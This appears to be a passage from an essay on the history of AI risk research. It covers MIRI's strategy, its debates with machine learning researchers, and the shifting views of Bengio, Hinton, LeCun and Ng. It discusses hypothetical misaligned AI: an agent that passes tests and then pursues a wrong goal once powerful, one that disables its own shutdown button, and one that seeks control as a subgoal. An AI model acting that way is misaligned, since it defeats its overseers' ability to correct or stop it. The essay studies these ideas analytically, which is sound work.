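From about 2006 until early 2013, MIRI put most of its effort into reaching the public, particularly through an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it would cut outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its term for a self-improving AI with humane values. It gave several reasons. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, whose prestige MIRI couldn't match, had begun to publicise AI risk. Academics paid little attention to research on strategy, such as how AI might develop, because it was speculative and relied on assumptions that many of them didn't share. But a mathematician could quickly grasp a clearly stated problem and enjoy working on it "whether or not they think it's a socially important problem". Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on one of MIRI's draft results within hours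 of its appearing online.

Mathematics was a way to avoid the stigma, whether or not MIRI thought of it this way. Someone could prove a theorem about programs that reason about themselves without mentioning human extinction to colleagues. But the people it attracted were mostly mathematicians. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 researchers attended its five workshops that year. Fifteen had doctorates, nine in mathematics and four in computer science, and only three of the 35 held faculty posts. MIRI ended the year with five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

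### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, met three critics of this strategy: Holden Karnofsky, co-head of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript, which was edited and partly paraphrased, so quotations from it are approximate.

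Much of the first half was about whether developers have to build safety into an AI from the start, which largely determines whom to recruit. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other narrow programs. He and Yudkowsky still didn't want to work on such systems, because they doubted that anyone could make one safe afterwards. If they were right, most machine learning researchers were building the wrong kind of system. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of handing MIRI's results to a random project that was about to destroy the world. He expected success only from a project that had been careful from the beginning, whether or not it was MIRI's own.

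Steinhardt instead thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add it to a design. Building it in from the start would take the least technical work but much more outreach, which MIRI had just cut. The outreach would presumably be needed to persuade the builders of general AI to adopt the design.

Yudkowsky's main objection to relying on machine learning was that good test results guarantee good behavior only in conditions like those of the tests, and superintelligence would change the conditions. Suppose an AI's real goal, unknown to its programmers, is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do this only by making people happy, so it passes ten thousand tests. Once it is powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it covers the world with them instead of making people happy.

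Steinhardt and Amodei replied that such a brittle AI would break down long before it became dangerous, because anything that works in the real world has to cope with constant change. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the world perfectly well and the misunderstanding would be the programmers'. He said an AI with a false belief can correct itself when its predictions fail, but nothing in the world corrects a wrong goal. This is a good answer, and Steinhardt and Amodei later came closer to it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which they co-wrote, includes a robot that switches off its own vision, an example closely related to the AI that manufactures smiles.

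### Whom to recruit

After lunch they discussed whether academics could help. Shortly before the break, Yudkowsky had said that MIRI probably couldn't persuade the field of AI even of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, though he wouldn't have been very surprised to be wrong. He was more confident that researchers would reject the "fragility of value", the claim that a future which leaves out a small part of what people care about might be worth almost nothing. Muehlhauser gave the example of a future where everything is right except that nobody is conscious. Amodei expected the whole field to accept that a paperclip maximiser was possible if somebody simply described it. Yudkowsky disagreed, citing a recent visit to MIT, where a conversation about keeping an AI's goals stable had turned into talk of letting machines go their own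 way, like children.

Yudkowsky was also out of touch with machine learning. When the talk turned to systems whose workings nobody understands, he said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". AlexNet had won the ImageNet competition a year earlier. Yudkowsky tried to make an exception for deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, and Steinhardt replied that these were rebranded neural networks. Yudkowsky's broader point was that researchers no longer admired a system for being mysterious, and Steinhardt agreed. But thinking that neural networks had lost was a serious mistake for someone who was helping to decide which researchers MIRI should approach.

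Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about at least one subject. Steinhardt thought companies would have good commercial reasons to work out how an AI should learn its goals, but he couldn't name anyone studying the general problem. Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years. Steinhardt then remembered related work, which Yudkowsky hadn't heard of, in which a program watches an expert drive and infers what the driver is trying to achieve. Less than two years later, FLI was funding three projects on systems that learn people's preferences by observing them, as Open Philanthropy noted. However, the money came from people worried about AI risk, not from companies with the commercial motives Steinhardt had in mind.

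Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agreed that the problem needed more people. Karnofsky saw "two different strategies for getting that person-power". MIRI could interest mathematicians in its problems, or it could pursue academics in Steinhardt's field, which he preferred. He argued that the problem was too hard for a team that Yudkowsky trained himself, and that it had to become a discipline like string theory, with a large and varied community of brilliant academics. He thought academics lacked the habit of choosing problems by their importance, but he expected good research to follow if MIRI could interest them for some other reason.

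Yudkowsky complained that people who invented theories of Friendly AI didn't attack their own ideas as computer security experts do. Karnofsky replied that people treated any subject this way when they didn't take it seriously, and that outsiders often say stupid things about a new field until it gains some credibility. Steinhardt suspected Yudkowsky of judging newcomers by how far they agreed with him, and advised him not to judge anyone by their proposals for at least the first hundred hours. Amodei called Yudkowsky's argument circular, because all the evidence about academics' failings came from the one subject they had hardly studied.

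Yudkowsky also based much of his strategy on the experience of the Foresight Institute, which had spent years promoting research on nanotechnology. The lesson he took was that "Foresight tried academic engagement and it didn't work." The others got into an argument about the physics of very small computers and didn't ask why Foresight's approach had failed or whether AI was a similar case.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both disputed that MIRI was ignoring universities. Muehlhauser said he saw engaging academia as a large part of his job, and Yudkowsky pointed to his lecture at MIT. Karnofsky thought MIRI should have been talking to people who worked on AI instead of settling for whichever academics would listen. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also feared that open research on safety would speed up general AI, since most of the work was building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard.

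### Explaining the problems

MIRI had trouble explaining its research problems even to sympathetic outsiders. Yudkowsky posed the problem of designing an agent with no reason to get rid of its own shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input every thousand steps and stops when it reads a 1. Yudkowsky said this didn't address the difficulty, because an intelligent agent on such a machine would build itself a new machine without that feature, or put a hand in front of the button. After a long exchange, Steinhardt said he understood the problem but thought researchers would have to solve several others first. A machine learning professor who came across the problem in a technical report would probably have given up much sooner, since Steinhardt was already interested in AI safety and was talking to Yudkowsky in person.

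MIRI (2014) published the transcript with a summary of the disagreements. According to the summary, Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English would be enough, because academics are trained to turn a problem into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky wrote that he treasured "such miracles" but didn't rely on them. He believed MIRI had to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before anyone else could take over.

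The problem that MIRI had prepared most carefully for outsiders was the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose an AI that reasons in a formal system *T* plans to build an improved successor and let it take any action it can prove safe in *T*. To check that such proofs are reliable, the AI first tries to prove in *T*, for every action, that "if *T* proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". But the logician Martin Löb proved that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*", then *T* also proves *S*. An AI that proved all its successor's proofs reliable would therefore have a proof that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. To avoid this, it can trust only a successor that reasons in a weaker system than *T*, and that successor can trust only one that reasons in a still weaker system.

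Yudkowsky told the group that the Löbian obstacle might not matter for real AI. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to start working on. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times and had always assumed he meant the obstacle was minor. Steinhardt was more excited by the question of how an AI could learn a person's goals.

### The case for logic and decision theory

MIRI's 2014 research agenda kept to this kind of mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* is mostly about how to design highly reliable agents. This includes decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove) and how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself. The paper deals more briefly with error tolerance and how to specify human values.

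Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as director, defended the approach in a post that MIRI (2015) published in July. He looked for problems that people couldn't solve even if the task were much easier. One example was a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to get a high score from an indestructible box, programmers would know in principle what to do. The computer could try out every possible program, up to some size, as a model of the box, discard those that contradict its observations, and choose the actions that the remaining models predict will score best. But no box gives out a score for diamond, so the computer would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep track of them when it discovers quantum mechanics and has to rebuild the model. Nobody knew how to write such a program, however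 much computing power they had.

Soares compared this to the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly, given enough time. No real computer could follow Shannon's method to the end, and it took decades of practical work before Deep Blue beat the world champion. But Soares doubted that anyone who knew as little as Poe could have begun that work.

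He also gave a real example of Yudkowsky's worry about testing. In 2002 two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used a search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its solutions turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The researchers would have missed this in a simulation unless they had thought to include radio waves.

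These reasons are serious and unrelated to stigma, but they also led MIRI away from machine learning. Soares kept only problems that ordinary AI research was unlikely to address, and he regarded deep learning as a tool for tasks that people already knew how to do in principle. Few of the problems on his list would have called for the skills of machine learning researchers.

MIRI published much of its work informally. A paper on the Löbian obstacle had taken about two months of researchers' time, so Yudkowsky tried describing the next problem in a Facebook group and leaving others to turn his notes into posts on LessWrong. MIRI released the results of the last workshop of 2013 as seven of its own technical reports. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) also lists four papers written for journals and four chapters in a peer-reviewed book, but these covered strategy rather than the mathematics. Muehlhauser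 found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described, and concluded that Friendly AI didn't have to be an "alien" research programme. He also reported that the top researchers he approached complained most often that MIRI's work was not formal or clear enough.

### The machine learning agenda and an outside review

In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on machine learning, and in August it confirmed that it would split its time between the two (MIRI 2016). Jessica Taylor, who led the new work, argued in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) that general AI might well have a lot in common with existing learning systems. Taylor (2016) considered how to get a system to find a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic", such as filling the world with robotic laboratories that work quickly but damage the biosphere. This resembles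 the problem of side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016. Soares attributed the second agenda to new researchers with their own ideas, and denied that MIRI's strategy had changed. MIRI ranked stronger ties with other researchers third among its priorities for 2016–17, behind technical progress and a larger team.

Later in 2016, Open Philanthropy published a review of five recent results from MIRI's older agenda. It had consulted eight outside academics and four technical advisers (Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah). The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers thought a bright graduate student without a supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years. The strong consensus was that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy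 gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $3 million over two years. It renewed its support the following year with $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017).

In MIRI's defence, the four advisers had just published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so they had already chosen a different approach. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not the research was good, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much longer discussions. But deep learning has since produced all the most capable AI systems, so the advisers' objection looks stronger now than it did then.

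### Which came first

MIRI chose to focus on mathematics in April 2013, more than a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out and 22 months before Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. The public dismissals of 2014 and 2015 came too late to explain that choice, or Yudkowsky's low opinion of academics in October 2013.

But he and Muehlhauser were reacting to years of indifference. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had talked to AI developers about the problem and found that they weren't necessarily aware of it. In a January 2014 conversation with Steinhardt, summarised by MIRI (2014), Muehlhauser said that researchers would tell him AI was 300 years away, then admit that they hadn't read anything about when it might arrive. Most had never thought much about the long-term future of AI, so they could hardly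 have rejected the arguments for informed reasons. Others wrote as though advanced AI would be fairly easy to make safe. Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether they believed this or said it because it was best for their "funding and social status".

Steinhardt defended machine learning researchers, arguing that they knew how quickly their field was moving and had no reason to think that MIRI had better data. He added that long-range predictions had a terrible record, and that an academic could work on the next fundamental problem whether general AI was 30 or 100 years away. Muehlhauser disagreed, arguing that a researcher who thinks AI is more than 150 years off should perhaps be working on biosecurity instead.

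The field's indifference to AI risk began before MIRI was founded in 2000. Stuart Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away thinking that most people in the field had no interest in the long-term effects of major advances in AI. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell blamed this on several things, including the pull of more immediate research, the feeling that warnings were an attack on the field, and the subject's association with science fiction and with a fringe that usually lacked strong technical credentials. He thought the key obstacle was the lack of a technical framework, without which government funding was unlikely. MIRI was trying to supply one, but in a form that few machine learning researchers could use.

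MIRI's behaviour also added to the stigma, according to Open Philanthropy. It wrote that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and it believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive, or reluctant to do safety research "for fear of being associated with MIRI and its ideas". It gave no names or numbers, but its advisers included machine learning researchers who knew both sides, and it was criticising an organisation it had just decided to fund. If it was right, stigma and the choices of safety researchers overlap as explanations, because MIRI's behaviour led some researchers to avoid the subject to protect their reputations.

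### Whether courting researchers worked

Steinhardt had told Muehlhauser that, to appeal to AI researchers, he would talk about the harm that badly engineered software can do as people rely on it more, and leave out self-improving superintelligence. He would offer a well-defined next problem, preferably with a way to measure progress, because "people tend to work on what they can evaluate". He thought the safety of autonomous systems was very important, but he disagreed with some of the first claims he saw on MIRI's website, such as the orthogonality thesis. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, but some people he knew disliked it because they expected it to attract work that was "barely valuable at all".

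Both had a point. Steinhardt and Amodei followed much the same advice in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and research on reliability grew. But Open Philanthropy later worried that some of FLI's grants had paid for work the recipients would have done anyway.

The Future of Humanity Institute had some success with a version of Yudkowsky's shutdown problem. Its researcher Stuart Armstrong worked with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on how people could repeatedly interrupt a learning system without it learning from the interruptions. According to the institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* (2016), more than a hundred media articles mentioned their paper, and the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg promoted it on Twitter. That year, Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI also presented a game theory result with Jan Leike, an associate of the institute, at UAI, an established AI conference.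 So researchers did respond when somebody put the problems in terms they knew. But Legg had worried about superintelligence for years, and although FLI offered funding to the whole field, only about six of the winners worked mainly on machine learning.

MIRI could have tested Karnofsky's strategy cheaply. It expected a workshop for up to eight people to cost about $5,000. If respondents to the 2016 survey were representative, nearly 140 of the authors contacted for it thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Eighteen workshops, enough for all of them, would have cost $90,000, or about 5% of what MIRI spent in 2015. MIRI had no list of these people, and many might have declined to come. But even a few workshops would have shown whether they had stayed away from the problem because they feared for their reputations or because nobody had asked them to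 work on it.

### Insularity after the stigma faded

Critics still accuse safety researchers of keeping to themselves. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says they have built a separate system of funders, training programmes and online forums, mostly around San Francisco and London, where colleagues are often also friends or partners. It argues that their ideas get too little outside scrutiny as a result. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of language models ignore the established conferences and "reinvent" existing methods. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so this criticism comes from inside the system.

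Several people quoted in the essay defend the system, mainly for its speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that people who expect general AI within two years don't want to stand around writing. Adam Gleave, founder of the research group FAR.AI, points out that most machine learning researchers have already seen the big papers on Twitter before a conference begins. Peer review in the field is also in poor shape, and overworked reviewers are handing the job to chatbots.

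Speed is a fair answer to the charge of avoiding conferences, since the rest of machine learning also publishes online first. But it doesn't excuse ignorance of earlier work, because a paper posted overnight can still cite it. Safety researchers outside universities told David Krueger that they stayed out of machine learning venues mainly because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

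Stigma is a poor explanation today for safety researchers' habit of working apart. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics considered the field "very fringe", but Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. The habit may have begun when few academics would listen, but convenience and private money have helped it continue. Cost is a newer reason for academics to leave the work to others, since training a leading model takes more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars.

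## Why some leading sceptics changed their minds after 2020 and others did not

Around 2020, alignment became useful to researchers who had no interest in AI risk. Alignment is the work of making a system's goals match what people want. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could write essays and simple programs, but getting it to do so took skill. It had learned only to continue a text plausibly, so a user who typed a question might get a list of further questions instead of an answer. Researchers fixed much of this with reward modelling. People pick the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and researchers then train the language model to score well with that network.

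David Krueger, who became a professor soon afterwards, had always been surprised that so few colleagues took up alignment out of curiosity, since it raised new and basic questions of the kind scientists usually enjoy. He says they finally took it up because it was useful in practice, and that concern about extinction had little to do with it. Within a few years, the usual attitude was that alignment was obviously a problem but not an existential risk.

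Krueger describes a period when students already wanted to work on alignment but their professors still called it a waste of time, as professors had once said of deep learning. The professors may have sincerely thought so, but a student who needs a supervisor's approval can't go ahead either way. Krueger doesn't say how many students gave up. His comparison with deep learning suggests that some of the resistance was the kind any new topic meets.

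In 2021, and more so in 2022, professors at least as senior as Krueger began telling him that they were seriously worried about human extinction and asking what they should do. An "aura of taboo" remained, he says, and researchers would hint at the concern and see how the other person reacted before saying more. Hinting carries little risk, but if ten researchers are each waiting for the others to speak and two of them discover their shared concern this way, the other eight still don't know about it.

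Krueger was the obvious person for worried colleagues to approach, so he probably met more of them than most people did. The median probability that respondents to the anonymous surveys gave to an outcome as bad as extinction was the same in 2022 as in 2016. Still, by his dates, technical work on alignment grew while talking about extinction was taboo, which suggests that the taboo had not been the main obstacle to that work. The private worry also began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

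### Bengio's two explanations

Yoshua Bengio has explained several times why he changed his mind. He says that AI improved much faster than he expected, and that he had avoided thinking about where it might lead.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 blog post, Bengio recalls that he first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures. He found some, and took them as a sign that it was still far from deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to deep learning. Within a month or two he was impressed, because ChatGPT had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and usually produced at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4 was better still, probably just because OpenAI had used more computing power and more or better data. Bengio had argued in his papers that such systems lacked essential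 ingredients. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Yoshua Bengio had known the arguments about controlling advanced AI long before he revised his estimate of when it might arrive. Krueger had put them to him while a student, and in 2019 Bengio read a preprint of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which began to convince him that making such systems safe would be hard. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he told the journalist Garrison Lovely that when his estimate changed, it was like "one plus one equals two", because nobody knew how to make such a system safe and it might arrive in five years.

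On this account, Bengio responded as a scientist should to new evidence about when human-level AI might arrive. But that evidence doesn't fully explain his change of mind. Lovely put Bengio's earlier estimate at 20 to 100 years, and Bengio agreed. By Russell's asteroid argument, someone who thinks human-level AI could arrive in 20 years and suspects it will be hard to control already has a reason to want work on controlling it to start. Bengio more or less held both beliefs in 2019, but he continued his research as before.

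He explains this by his wish to think well of his work. In the blog post, he says he had understood Russell's argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for his own career, and had carried on "somehow looking the other way". In an interview recorded in April 2026 by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said he had been "hiding behind the belief" that people would enjoy the benefits of AI long before it became dangerous. He denied that money was the reason, saying that he was trying to make AI smarter and "you want to feel good about your work". He thinks rational argument alone seldom overcomes such a feeling, and that in his case it took love for his children and for a grandchild who was a year old in 2023.

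The blog post does not mention fear of what colleagues would think, although Bengio discussed taboos among AI researchers that October in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023). He had less to fear than almost anyone, because by 2019 he had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and led a large institute. His case is therefore evidence that he did not believe in the risk and had a motive not to, since disbelief was more comfortable, but it is hardly evidence of stigma.

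Bengio may be judging his earlier self too harshly, as people who change their minds often do. Explanations by motive also work equally well against anyone, and while a motive can explain why a person never examined an argument properly, it has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. Bengio's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that critics similarly accuse people who worry about AI of having read too much science fiction or wanting their safety work to matter, which he finds frustrating and unpersuasive. Bengio accepted that there was no substitute for answering the other side's arguments one by one.

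### Hinton and digital intelligence

Geoffrey Hinton attributes his change of mind almost entirely to what machines can do. He had already told the New Yorker in 2015 that a less intelligent species might lose control of a more intelligent one, but he later changed his estimate of when that might happen. In March 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 or less. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes him giving his old estimate as "30 to 50 years or even longer". The figures for his old estimate differ slightly, and he had probably never worked out a precise date, but he clearly came to expect it sooner.

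Hinton had also come to think that digital minds might be better than biological ones. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports on a talk he gave that May, days after announcing that he was leaving Google. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. But many copies of one model can run on different machines and immediately share what each learns, while people have to explain things to each other.

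A rough calculation shows how large this advantage could be. Bengio, who credits Hinton with the point, gives the speed of spoken language as 39 bits a second. If a network has a trillion connections and stores the strength of each as a 16-bit number, reading them all aloud at that speed would take about 13,000 years. A cable that carries 100 billion bits a second would copy them in under three minutes. Many of those bits are surely redundant, but reading even 1% of them aloud would take about 130 years.

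Hinton then gave his own version of Steve Omohundro's old argument, saying that a system that can set its own subgoals soon finds that getting more control is "a very good subgoal".

Geoffrey Hinton cited his age, 75, and his change of mind among his reasons for leaving Google. In its headline, Popular Science added a wish to speak openly. If he did feel constrained, the constraint came from his job, since a company has obvious reasons not to want a vice president calling its technology a threat to humanity. That would keep a researcher quiet even in a field where discussing AI risk carried no stigma.

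Hinton and Bengio both thought the danger was remote, and revised that opinion when they saw what language models could do. Neither describes having secretly agreed with the safety researchers for years. Their accounts are good evidence about two of the field's most influential people, but poor evidence about their students, who had much more to lose.

### The statement of May 2023

Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that for most of his time in the field, human extinction was a taboo topic and researchers feared that talking about it would hurt their careers. He also said that he initiated a public statement on the subject in 2023.

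On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks runs, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, along with dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers who had signed it. Hinton and Bengio were at the top of the list, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading laboratories. Many signatories worked in ordinary university departments, including Phillip Isola of MIT, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto.

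The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in its introduction that it aims to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. The organisers were thus trying to end what they believed was pluralistic ignorance.

The new letter's brevity suited that purpose. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a much longer letter that called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful systems. Meyer (2023) contrasted the two in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, where the new one was short enough to quote in full. A researcher who signed the pause letter had to accept a policy, a time limit and several paragraphs of reasons. Suppose that 80% of researchers who worry about extinction would accept any one further claim, and that their opinions on different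 claims are independent. Only about a third of them would then accept a letter that added five claims (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Signing the one-sentence statement was also safer for a researcher's reputation. Krueger's labmates had looked at him as if he were crazy when he said that a machine would eat the Earth, but the statement included no scenario to laugh at. And because the centre published hundreds of names together, nobody had to be the first to speak publicly.

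A signature is still weak evidence of how likely the signer thinks extinction is, or of what they think should be done. But it is better evidence that they believe in AI risk than a signature on the January 2015 letter, which did not mention extinction.

The old complaint about seriousness persisted. Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere for AI, said at a conference in June that she hoped "as a technical field, we can have a more serious discussion" (Brownell, 2023, *Cohere for AI head urges 'a more serious discussion' on AI risk*). Governments were more receptive. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* noted that the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction a few months earlier, but a new federal research plan called for work on existential risk from AI. The plan came out a week before the statement, so officials had already begun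 to change their minds.

Bengio told Lovely that autumn, with a laugh, that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had gone from about 0.1% to "maybe" 5%. He may have been right if he meant people who actively studied it, but his figure was far too low if he meant people who thought it mattered, since 39% of respondents to the 2016 survey had called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field. In the second case, one of the best-connected people in machine learning would have badly underestimated his colleagues' concern, the kind of misjudgment that defines pluralistic ignorance.

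### LeCun's different machine

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He has since left Meta, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of AMI Labs and a professor at New York University. In May 2026 he called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and said they had made some high school students depressed, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

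In 2017 LeCun expected human-level machines to take decades, but Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he now thinks they could arrive within 5 to 10 years. That is within the range that alarmed Bengio in 2023. A nearer date was enough to worry Bengio, who already suspected that control would be hard, but it has not worried LeCun because he thinks engineers will be able to build the machines safely.

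LeCun agrees that nobody can guarantee what a language model will do, because its training covers only a tiny part of the prompts that people might type. But he regards this as a fault of language models rather than of intelligence in general, according to Stellar Moments, a podcast summary. He wants to replace them with what he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would receive an explicit objective, and guardrails would constrain it each time it acted, whatever it had learned in training. He compares the danger to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation have made very safe.

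This expands on the answer he gave Russell in 2019 and has the same weakness, that designers may not foresee every harm. It also depends on objective-driven systems replacing language models before anyone builds a dangerous language model, and so far the most capable systems are still language models.

Bengio's research begins from a similar diagnosis. He thinks companies are playing "cat-and-mouse" with the faults of their models, and he wants to train a different kind of system, which he calls Scientist AI. It would estimate what is true instead of imitating what people say. It could then be used to estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and to block the action if the probability is too high. Fortune (2026) reports that this idea has made him far more optimistic than he was three years earlier, when he felt "desperate". Both he and LeCun put their hopes in a new design.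 But Bengio thinks the existing one is leading toward danger and has asked companies not to let untrusted AI systems design their successors, while LeCun has said that today's systems pose no catastrophic risk.

Many researchers share at least part of LeCun's view. In Field's survey, only 27% of respondents agreed that existing kinds of machine learning could produce general AI. Respondents who expected future AI to be a tool without its own goals also tended to think that anyone could switch it off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. People who see AI this way have little reason to change their minds when it becomes more powerful.

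LeCun has evidently been willing to listen. In his July 2024 post *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio mentions many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun".

### Ng and the charge of hype

Andrew Ng wrote in his newsletter, The Batch (2023), that he too had sought out people who worried about AI causing human extinction and asked how they thought it could happen. They described someone using AI to make a bioweapon, or an AI wiping out humanity inadvertently. Ng was not persuaded, and wrote that he himself feared the harm such sensational claims would do.

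A year later, in a letter in The Batch, he questioned the motives of people warning about AI. He argued that some companies had used the supposed danger to push for rules that would burden their competitors, including those that give their models away, and that a few entrepreneurs had used it to interest investors. He had also seen people begin with mild warnings, enjoy the attention and praise, and become more alarmist over time. Bengio explained the sceptics' views in a similar way, by their wish to feel good about their work, but neither explanation does much to settle who is right about the risk.

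Ng has kept to this theme in 2026. In March he attacked what he called an anti-AI coalition, according to gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026). The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarises an interview in which he accused a "handful" of large laboratories of exaggerating the risks so that regulation would protect their position. He also dismissed fears of a job apocalypse, although in the 2010s he had said people should worry about job losses instead of killer robots.

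His main argument in 2015 was that nobody could do useful work on the problem yet. That is hard to maintain now that companies employ whole teams on alignment, and the charge of hype has largely taken its place. LeCun makes the same charge. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) quotes him as saying in May that CEOs have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". LeCun also has an interest, since AMI Labs is developing an alternative to those products. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling" and compares them to Ford publishing a glossy report on how its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames.

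In 2015 Bengio feared that talk of catastrophe would frighten investors away, but ten years later critics say that companies use it to attract them. Investment is far higher than it was in 2015, so Bengio's fear has not come true. The critics' suspicion is reasonable up to a point, because a company that profits from seeming powerful and would like to help write the rules for its rivals is an unreliable source on how dangerous its product is.

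Some people go further and say that AI executives invented the idea of AI risk. Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI researchers, replied in 2026 with a list of what she had been doing each year since 2008. In 2009, the year before DeepMind began, she was arguing about AI risk with a handful of people in California. In 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, she attended a debate in England on whether global poverty, animal welfare or extinction was the most pressing cause, and extinction won. Her 2016 survey asked about extinction five years before Anthropic was founded.

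Grace's dates show that the companies did not invent the idea of AI risk. Companies could still exploit it, since an executive can use an idea commercially even if other people, or the executive, sincerely believe it. But the charge of exploiting it is weak against Hinton, who left his company, and against the hundreds of university researchers in the surveys, who had no product to sell.

### Disagreement without ridicule

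Sceptics in 2026 can make their case without joking or questioning people's motives. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) accept much that sceptics of the 2010s denied. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

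A safety researcher can dispute every step of this argument without anyone being called a crank. For example, if progress on easily verified tasks carries over to open-ended ones, the chasm will close. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) likewise examines each step in the argument that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete, from the intelligence explosion to a machine with lethal goals. Hardly any leading sceptics published anything so systematic in 2015.

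### What it costs to speak now

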